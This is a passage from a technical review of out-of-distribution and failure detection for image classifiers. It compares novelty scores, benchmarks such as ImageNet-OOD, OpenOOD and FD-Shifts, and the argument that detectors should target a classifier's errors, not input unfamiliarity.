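A network with three classes may have unusually poor features, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three sets of unfamiliar pictures: close-ups of textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and a harder set that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). It contains objects ranging from fried eggs to capacitors, none of them among the 1,000 classes. The test had four steps:

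1. Run familiar and unfamiliar pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features, to tell the two groups apart.
3. Measure its AUROC on pictures from both groups that it has not seen.
4. Compare this with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the same features.

Li and colleagues call the linear classifier an oracle because, unlike a real detector, it is trained on examples of the unfamiliar pictures it has to detect. If even the oracle confuses some unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones, they attribute the error to the two having indistinguishable features.

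Ordinary detectors do worse than the oracle, largely because of irrelevant features, which vary a lot but don't help distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation across the familiar and unfamiliar features combined, and kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

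A simple calculation shows how irrelevant features can weaken detection so much. Suppose a network has a single class and 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1. Unfamiliar pictures differ in only one feature, which is higher by 3. The oracle finds that feature and reaches an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.97 on that feature alone but only 0.58 on all 512, because the squared distance then includes 511 terms of chance variation. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 32, while the shift in the useful feature adds 9 on average.

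Which features are useful depends on what the unfamiliar pictures show, so a developer can't simply keep the useful ones. The 32 feature directions that helped one of the transformers detect ImageNet-OOD pictures made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures.

Li and colleagues describe the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, which is a little too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the pictures. Their other description of the oracle, as a proxy for the best possible detector, is safer. A detector with no unfamiliar examples to learn from is still unlikely to beat the oracle by much.

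### Confidence in the wrong places

Overlapping features also affect scores based on a network's outputs, because the network computes its outputs from those features. Li and colleagues tested four such scores on 14 ImageNet networks and the same three sets of unfamiliar pictures. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the energy score, the highest logit and the entropy of the predicted probabilities all averaged over 60%. An app that used softmax confidence would give no warning for about two in three unfamiliar pictures, while still raising a false alarm for one familiar picture in twenty. On pictures of striped textures, all four scores were close to chance, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects.

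The opposite error, flagging familiar objects as unfamiliar, also occurs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a coffee mug on it. If two labels fit equally well, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so softmax confidence is low even when the picture is ordinary. When Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of the unfamiliar objects would therefore also flag a large share of these photographs.

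Combining feature-based and output-based scores has helped only in some tests, though it could catch more unfamiliar objects if the two scores fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues added a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score and found an improvement for some networks on textures, but no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, didn't consistently beat the simple scores either.

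Another approach estimates how uncertain the network's weights are, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. This uncertainty comes from limited training data, so it shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, it would disappear, even though the classifier would still encounter just as many dogs, which it was never trained on. In a small experiment with a Bayesian classifier, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data from the familiar classes.

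### How researchers build and clean the test sets

All these figures depend on the unfamiliar pictures actually being unfamiliar, and in older test sets many are not. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes two kinds of contamination. The classes can overlap, as when a test set includes hayfields and ImageNet already has a class for hay, or a familiar object can appear by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. If a detector correctly treats the airplane as familiar, the benchmark still counts a miss.

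NINCO, short for "no ImageNet class objects", is a dataset made in response to this problem. Selecting the images by hand made it cleaner but fairly small, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Yang and colleagues are also concerned that, because NINCO's images don't come from ImageNet, they may differ from it in style or in how people collected them, and a detector could respond to those differences instead of the new objects.

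Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K also came from. They first removed the 1,000 familiar classes in ImageNet-1K, along with every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently (it doesn't list cattle under herbivores, for instance), and any classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a familiar one. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the familiar ones by eye, and six hours removing mislabelled pictures. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

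The cleaning makes the scores more trustworthy but also removes some of the hardest cases. For example, the set leaves out violas because in most photographs nobody can tell them from violins, which are an ImageNet class. That is a good reason to exclude them from a benchmark, but people will still photograph violas. The set also has no animals, so it can't include a case like the dogs and cats.

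OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark that combines several such sets. For ImageNet-1K, version 1.5 uses NINCO and a set called SSB-hard as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, textures and a varied collection called OpenImage-O as far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pictures come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A "full-spectrum" version also includes corrupted or restyled pictures of known objects, which count as familiar. On this version, the average AUROC for ImageNet-1K falls from 0.81 to 0.67 for softmax confidence and from 0.89 to 0.77 for SCALE, one of the strongest recent detectors, according to leaderboard figures reproduced in *COOkeD*.

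### Changes of style set off detectors more than new objects do

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, a set of new objects in a familiar style, to find out what detectors respond to. They compared it with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. A detector of new objects should give ImageNet-OOD the higher novelty scores, but all nine detectors they tested usually gave the higher scores to ImageNet-R. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.48, and the newer methods were worse, with 0.39 for the energy score and 0.36 for ViM. On black-and-white sketches of familiar objects, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples fell to 0.26.

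Cartoons may look less like the training photographs than the ImageNet-OOD pictures do, so Yang and colleagues compared pictures that were similarly far from their closest matches in ImageNet-1K, using a separate network to measure the distance. The newer detectors still detected the restyled pictures more easily.

The classifier labelled one photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and the detectors ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked it as more familiar than only 62% of ImageNet-OOD. Taking the photograph from closer up could therefore make a user much more likely to get a warning about a correct answer.

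Part of this sensitivity is present before training. Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, for which every picture is equally unfamiliar, so the AUROC should have been 0.5. It was 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred pictures as more novel than ordinary ones and noisy pictures as less novel.

Results on ImageNet-OOD cast doubt on some of the reported progress. On OpenImage-O, a method called ASH, which discards a network's weaker features before scoring, beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH was 0.3 points worse than softmax confidence, and none of the eight newer methods beat it by as much as one point. Both datasets contain new objects, so the earlier gains probably came largely from differences in how people collected the pictures.

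### The gap between near and far objects

Recent work has widened the difference between easy and hard cases. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared their own detector with 21 others on OpenOOD. Theirs passes each feature through a fitted curve before computing the energy score. It had the highest average on ImageNet-1K:

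| Novelty score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mondal and colleagues' detector | 0.782 | 0.962 |

The 2026 detector makes 75% fewer ranking errors than softmax confidence, a method from 2016, on far-OOD pictures, but only 9% fewer on near-OOD ones. The far-OOD result may be slightly inflated, because the benchmark's rules have developers tune their detectors on pictures from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets.

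The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, which has ten very different classes. The best detector in the same comparison scored 0.906 on near-OOD pictures and 0.930 on far-OOD ones. CombOOD is an exception on ImageNet-1K, with a near-OOD score of 0.952 on the OpenOOD leaderboard, higher than its far-OOD score of 0.902. However, it scored only 0.788 on the near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100, and *COOkeD* left it out of tests on other datasets because of implementation problems, so it is hard to say how general the result is.

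In industrial sorting, the camera, lighting and background never change, so OOD detection might seem easier. Krumpl and colleagues photographed food and other small objects as they fell through a sorting machine, collecting 3.1 million images in 444 classes. They trained networks on four tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, and the networks reached accuracies of 93% to 96%. They used other foods as near-OOD inputs, non-food items such as glass and stones as far-OOD inputs, and ordinary photographs as an extreme case.

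The best of 22 detectors was GRAM, which checks whether features at several layers of the network occur in their usual combinations. It caught nearly all the ordinary photographs but missed 35.7% of the other foods and 19.8% of the non-food items. Softmax confidence missed 69% of the other foods, 61% of the non-food items and 57% of the ordinary photographs. These results are for detectors allowed to reject 5% of good food, a rate that Krumpl and colleagues say is typically unacceptable in practice. With the limit at 1%, GRAM missed 55% of the other foods and 37% of the non-food items.

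In an almond-sorting task, 93% of rye flakes passed as almond products, which they resemble. So did 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, though Krumpl and colleagues note that a person can clearly distinguish these from almond products.

A developer also can't choose a detector from a general ranking. GRAM, clearly the best detector on the sorting machine, scored 0.617 on near-OOD pictures in Mondal and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, far below softmax confidence. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects give a network more orderly features, which helps detectors that rely on those features.

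### Larger models and models trained on captions

If classifiers miss unfamiliar objects because they learn too few features, training on far more varied pictures should help, and to some extent it does. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Above about 75% accuracy, the data used for the first stage of training mattered more. Detection improved most sharply in models trained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD, so those models had probably already learned about the "unfamiliar" objects.

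The largest model in the study was a version of DINOv2, a family of networks trained on a huge collection of unlabeled pictures. Even with this model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the real detectors did much worse. Detectors that used scores based on the model's outputs accepted roughly half of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar at the usual threshold.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a much better result with a smaller DINOv2 model. They used its features unchanged and measured how far each test picture was from the nearest ImageNet-1K training pictures. The average FPR95 was 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, another set of hard cases. This is the strongest evidence against general pessimism about near-OOD detection, though it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues,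 who used other detectors and a different test set. Oddly, the same method missed 29% of pictures in four supposedly easier sets, two of which contain photographs of scenes where familiar objects may well appear. DINOv2 was also probably trained on the pictures in ImageNet-O, though without their labels, because its training data included ImageNet-21K.

The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' diagnosis. DINOv2 learns without labels, so its training doesn't favour only the features that separate 1,000 chosen classes. When Zhao and colleagues trained it further on the ImageNet-1K labels, detection got worse on three of the four easier sets.

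CLIP instead learns from pictures paired with captions, so a developer can turn it into a classifier by supplying the class names. It compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. If no phrase matches much better than the others, the picture is probably unfamiliar. Because CLIP was trained on pictures of a vast range of objects, one might expect it to tell a dog from a cat even when the list includes "cat" but not "dog".

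However, it does poorly on near-OOD pictures. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested it with all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Their improved score, based on the gap between the highest logit and the next ones, missed 77% of the pictures in NINCO, 72% in ImageNet-O and 75% in ImageNet-OOD. With only 100 class names, the average miss rate fell to 44%. A longer list gives an unfamiliar object more names it could match.

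How well CLIP detects unfamiliar objects also depends on the kind of picture. *COOkeD* tested several CLIP-based detectors on textures, with some kinds of texture held out as near-OOD. None had an AUROC above 0.70, although the same detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on far-OOD pictures. One method adds words unrelated to the familiar classes, so that an unfamiliar object can match one of those instead. This helped on ImageNet but worsened the near-OOD results on textures, where an unrelated word is of little use because the new texture closely resembles a known one.

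*COOkeD* averages the predictions of three classifiers: an ordinary one, CLIP with class names, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. With a large version of CLIP, the AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 0.817 for near-OOD pictures and 0.952 for far-OOD ones. On the held-out textures, the near-OOD score rose to 0.81. The ensemble also labels familiar pictures more accurately, but in nearly one in five near-OOD comparisons on ImageNet-1K, it still rates the unfamiliar picture as more familiar than the familiar one.

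### Training on example outliers

The methods so far learn nothing about unfamiliar inputs as such. Outlier exposure changes this by adding a second collection of pictures to the training, for which the network should be unsure of its answer. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels on familiar pictures. The second term penalises the network for giving one label a higher probability than the others on an outlier, since $u$ gives every label the same probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

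The gains can be large. In Liang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 from 37% to 15%. But the average hides big differences between test sets:

| Unfamiliar pictures | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.3% | 2.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 25.8% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 35.8% |
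| MNIST handwritten digits | 23.6% | 25.9% |

The standard outliers for this benchmark, a set called TIN-597, were prepared in the style of Tiny ImageNet, which would explain why the misses on Tiny ImageNet nearly vanish. The training didn't help with the handwritten digits in MNIST, which look nothing like those outliers, and Li and colleagues also found no improvement there.

Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure made their CIFAR-10 network less accurate on ordinary test pictures, and reduced its accuracy by over 10% on pictures of known objects that came from other sources or had added corruption. A picture of a familiar truck from a new camera shares some features with the outliers, which the network has learned to be unsure about. For a user with an unusual camera, the app would give more wrong answers than before. Li and colleagues argue that developers should choose between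 a model that handles pictures from a new camera and one that only flags them, since many would prefer the first.

A variant gives the network an extra label for "anything else". In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of anything else were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups. It was less reliable at flagging hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

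### When detection can be learned at all

The dependence on well-chosen examples has a theoretical counterpart. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm trained only on labelled familiar data can, for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar populations, get arbitrarily close to the best detector its type of model allows, however much data it has. The training data are the same whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, so the algorithm can't use them to determine which detector to choose.

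They also proved that, under mild conditions, learning fails when the two populations overlap, meaning that the same input could come from either. For example, if a photograph could show either a violin or a viola and the classifier was trained only on violins, the best decision depends on how many users own violas. The app should accept the picture if violas are rare and flag it if they are common, but violin photographs can't establish which is true, however many there are.

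Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable if the populations don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but it is so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

The theorem concerns guarantees across a range of possible situations, so it doesn't rule out a good detector for a particular situation. Like the proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath for generative models, it means some knowledge of the likely unfamiliar inputs has to come from outside the familiar training data. Roy and colleagues supplied that knowledge by training on photographs of rare skin conditions.

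## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a classifier gets wrong

Even a perfect detector, one that flagged every unfamiliar input and nothing else, would mislead users whenever the classifier was right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show both cases with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they brightened the photographs by a factor of 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at factors of 3 and 4 it fell to 55.2% and 37.9%. Their examples cover all four combinations:

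| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". A perfect detector stays silent, as it should. | An ordinary photograph of a frog with the wrong label. The detector stays silent, and the user gets no warning. |
| Unfamiliar input | A cat at four times the brightness, still labelled "cat". The flag casts doubt on a correct answer. | A dinosaur, which is not one of the ten classes. The flag warns of a real error. |

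Semantic shift guarantees an error because the true label isn't on the classifier's list. Under covariate shift the true label is on the list, but accuracy varies widely. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured this for several classifiers. A classifier that sorts pictures into broad classes such as "bird" fell from 92.7% accuracy to 63.6% on subtypes missing from its training data. One that looks for tumours in tissue slides fell from 94.0% to 73.9% on slides from a different hospital. But a classifier of wildlife photographs was slightly more accurate on pictures from new camera sites (74.0%) than on pictures from familiar ones (72.8%), so a warning on every picture from a new site would have marked the more reliable answers as suspect.

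Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, sort a classifier's errors by whether the input is familiar, belongs to a new class, or belongs to a known class but looks different from the training data. They note that research on OOD detection mostly deals with new classes.

### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin and colleagues propose giving up familiarity as the target. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

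$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging inputs outside this set. The set depends on the classifier, so retraining the classifier on the same data can change which inputs should be flagged.

One argument for the change is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. For example, it is unclear whether a photograph at twice the normal brightness counts as unfamiliar if the network still gets four in five such photographs right. It is usually much easier to tell whether an answer is wrong, at least with labelled test pictures. The proposal also requires little extra work, because researchers can keep the existing novelty scores and only have to check how well they predict wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs.

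Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each test picture, to find out how much the choice of target matters. They ran 54 tests, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures with two kinds of network. In the tests with new classes, every flag marked an error, but in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar pictures. With altered pictures, such as blurred or brightened ones, it missed a larger share of the errors and flagged many correct answers.

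The 7% probably understates the problem for an app, because unfamiliar pictures make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of what most users would upload. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar pictures classifies 1,000 of them and 1,000 from new classes. It gets 63 of the familiar pictures and all 1,000 of the others wrong, so a perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 50 pictures in 1,000 come from new classes, the network makes about 60 errors on familiar pictures and 50 on unfamiliar ones, so the same detector catches fewer than half of the errors.

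Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar pictures. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar pictures. Fitting it only to training pictures that the network labels correctly raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. With either fit, about 68% of the inputs it flagged were real errors.

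*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to cameras that help aircraft land. It widens the scope to all inputs on which the model is accurate enough, which suits tasks where a slightly inaccurate answer can still be safe.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues make a similar case on a larger scale. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, tests how well different scores detect a classifier's failures under many kinds of shift. It responds to three problems they see in earlier research:

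1. Four research fields try to detect a classifier's errors, but each uses its own tests and seldom compares its methods with the others'. Some of the tests can even reward a method for harming the classifier. If a method changes the training so that the classifier makes extra errors that are easy to spot, the method appears to spot errors better.
2. Most tests use either familiar pictures or new classes. They leave out covariate shift, although it may cause many of the errors in practice.
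3. Researchers say that OOD detection is meant to catch errors, then test whether it catches unfamiliar inputs.

They illustrate the third problem with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. Two of its eight test pictures show apes of a kind missing from the training data. Researchers could disagree about whether these apes are outliers that a detector should flag, but the classifier either recognises them as apes or doesn't. Pictures of a meerkat and a house number are easier to judge, because neither "ape" nor "bear" can be right. The usual OOD test also rewards a detector for letting through familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

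FD-Shifts uses six training collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides, and BREEDS, which has broad object classes. The covariate shifts include new camera sites, another hospital, new subtypes of known classes, and 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. For new classes, Jaeger and colleagues either held some classes out of training or used pictures from another collection. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

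Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Imagine that an app shows only its most confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers it shows, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Take five answers, ordered from most to least confident:

| Answers shown | Latest answer added | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
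|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 2/5 |

The average of the last column is about 0.20. (The benchmark's code interpolates between the points, which gives 0.16.) If the same two errors were in the last two places, the average would be 0.13, the best possible for a classifier that gets two in five wrong. If the classifier had got the third answer right, leaving only the last one wrong, the average would be 0.04. AURC therefore falls both when the classifier makes fewer errors and when its errors are ranked lower, which deals with the first problem on the list.

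No method beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Either plain softmax confidence or a version averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network was best or close to best on every familiar test set and every covariate shift. The table compares plain softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance for the vision transformer. AURC multiplied by 1,000 is the average number of wrong answers per 1,000 shown.

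| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar pictures | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Wildlife, new species | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers, with held-out digits as new classes | 147 | 124 |
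| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The novelty score performs better only on new classes, and only on some of them. Even there the comparison is biased in its favour, because Jaeger and colleagues removed the errors on familiar pictures before computing these figures. In an app where both kinds of error occur, any errors on familiar pictures that the novelty score missed would also count against it.

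Softmax confidence may have looked worse in earlier comparisons because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, so it can no longer rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by computing softmax at 64-bit precision.

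AURC also gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), some of them from the same research group, show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Suppose five answers are ranked by confidence and one is wrong. Moving the wrong answer from fifth place to fourth raises the average risk by 0.05, but moving it from second to first raises it by 0.20. They suggest dividing the number of wrong answers the app shows by the total number of inputs, including those it withholds answers for, so that each step adds the same amount (0.04 in this example). This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

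The result for familiar pictures seems to hold after the correction. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used both measures and found that simple probability scores best detected a classifier's ordinary errors, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Other scores did best on unfamiliar pictures, and which ones depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the pictures were.

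### Errors on familiar images

Most of the images a hospital's classifier receives should be familiar, and it will get some of them wrong. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) therefore tested nine confidence scores on familiar images alone. Their six datasets include chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Error rates could be high even on familiar images. For example, the kidney cell classifier got about a third of its test images wrong.

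None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat softmax confidence, including one based on distance from the class centres, which earlier work had found good at OOD detection. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result. An AUROC above 0.75 for telling wrong answers from right ones was achievable on every collection, so the scores carry some information about errors. But Bernhardt and colleagues say the share of missed errors is very high on most collections, even when the system raises a false alarm on 20% of correct answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means missing about 45% of errors at that false-alarm rate.

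A good ranking also doesn't make the displayed number trustworthy. In a simulation, Bernhardt and colleagues took a well-calibrated model's confidences, which ran from 0 to 1, and compressed them into the range from 0.9 to 1. The AUROC stayed at 0.82 because the order hadn't changed, but the model would now badly mislead users by showing "90% confident" beside answers that were almost certainly wrong.

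Scores that ignore a classifier's ordinary errors can still do very well in OOD benchmarks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested its 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. It split the familiar pictures into those the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong. The average AUROCs for three of the detectors were:

| Novelty score | Wrong against right, familiar pictures only | Unfamiliar against familiar and right | Unfamiliar against familiar and wrong |
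|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM, the detector that did best on the food-sorting machine, ranked second of the 21 here, but it scores familiar pictures the same whether the network classifies them correctly or not. The paper counts this as a strength because an OOD detector should respond only to unfamiliarity, but it is a serious weakness for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. Softmax confidence has trouble telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the network gets wrong. This lowers its benchmark score, though a user would want a warning about both kinds of picture.

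The training method also affects OOD detection. Across the 56 networks, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level reached with standard training, and declined slightly beyond that. Some detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, lost much more performance than others when a newer training method replaced the standard one. A developer who retrains an app's classifier to make fewer errors may therefore make the app's warnings less reliable.

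### A calculation with 1,000 inputs

Even a fairly good detector can leave most errors without a warning. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 inputs to an app are unfamiliar. The detector flags 60% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones, and the classifier gets 40% of the unfamiliar inputs and 8% of the familiar ones wrong. Suppose also that within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong, as GRAM's results suggest for familiar pictures.

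| | Inputs | Flagged | Wrong | Flagged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Familiar | 950 | 47.5 | 76 | 3.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77.5 | 96 | 15.8 |

The app flags about 78 inputs and gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 8.7% of the unflagged ones. Flagged answers are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrong, but four in five are still right. Roughly five in six errors (80 of 96) carry no warning.

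Whether such a flag is useful depends on how bad an error is compared with the trouble of checking an answer. Suppose a user can check any answer, for example by seeing a doctor, and the check always reveals any error. One flagged answer in five is wrong, so checking a flagged answer is worthwhile if an error is more than about 5 times as bad as a check. For an unflagged answer the figure is about 11.5 times. The flag changes the best decision only between those two figures, since below that range the user should check nothing and above it the user should check every answer. A missed melanoma is probably far more than 11.5 times as bad as a visit to a doctor, so this flag shouldn't affect whether a patient with a worrying mole makes an appointment.

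Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Assumption changed | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Errors with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.7% | 84% |
| The detector flags every unfamiliar input | 24% | 8.0% | 75% |
| The classifier gets every unfamiliar input wrong | 44% | 10.0% | 73% |
| Half of all inputs are unfamiliar | 38% | 17% | 49% |
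| Familiar inputs get as many flags as before, but 30% of the wrong answers among them get one | 45% | 6.6% | 64% |

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs helps little, because 76 of the 96 errors are on familiar ones. The developer gains more by putting the same number of flags on answers likely to be wrong, as in the last row. The flag then changes whether it is best to check an answer whenever an error is between about 2 and 15 times as bad as having to make a check. The 30% is realistic for softmax confidence, since the ResNet-50 networks' AUROC of 0.848 implies about 32% if the scores are bell-shaped.

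In the same calculation, a pure novelty flag does well under two conditions. If many inputs are unfamiliar, as they might be when people at home photograph whatever they like, about half of the errors come with a warning. If the unfamiliar inputs mostly belong to new classes, nearly half of the flagged answers are wrong.

### Combining confidence with novelty

Novelty scores can catch errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested several scores, setting each threshold to accept 95% of the network's correct answers on familiar pictures. On randomly generated noise images, softmax confidence missed 57%, while ViM, which also uses the network's features, missed 0.3%. On familiar pictures that the network got wrong,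 softmax confidence did better, missing 52% compared with ViM's 78%.

An app should flag both kinds of error, so Xia and Bouganis set the task of separating correct answers on familiar inputs from everything else. They call this selective classification in the presence of OOD data. Confusing a wrong answer on a familiar picture with an unfamiliar picture doesn't matter in this task, because the app should withhold its answer in both cases. Better OOD detection may therefore not improve performance on this task. In one of their tests, the energy score beat softmax confidence at OOD detection mainly because it rated the network's errors on familiar pictures as more familiar. It was no better at separating unfamiliar pictures from correct answers, and it was worse at spotting the errors.

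Their own method, SIRC, starts from softmax confidence and increases the warning score when the features look very unusual. With their recommended settings, one version of it amounts to

$$\text{warning score} = (1 - p_{\max})\,(1 + e^{\,k-3})$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the softmax confidence and $k$ is how many standard deviations the input's feature-based familiarity score lies below the average for familiar data. For a typical familiar picture, $k$ is near 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so confidence alone decides the ranking. At $k = 6$ the factor is 21. A picture with a confidence of 0.95 then scores 1.05 instead of 0.05, which puts it above a typical familiar picture with a confidence of only 0.5 (0.52).

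This kind of combination cut the share of noise images missed from 57% to 11%, while lowering the AUROC for spotting errors on familiar pictures by less than 0.002. When the feature score was useless, as on frames from colonoscopy videos, the combination performed about as well as softmax confidence. It didn't help with new classes that resembled the familiar ones, where 60% of pictures were missed with or without the feature score. Xia and Bouganis didn't test covariate shifts. The threshold still let through about half of the network's errors on familiar pictures.

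Another approach uses familiarity during training to make confidence more reliable. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) gives the example of a figure with a human body and a horse's head, which a network labels "horse" with 95% confidence. The method measures how typical each training picture is and adjusts training on unusual ones so that the network doesn't become as confident about them. On CIFAR-100 it improved AURC by more than 5% over the best earlier method.

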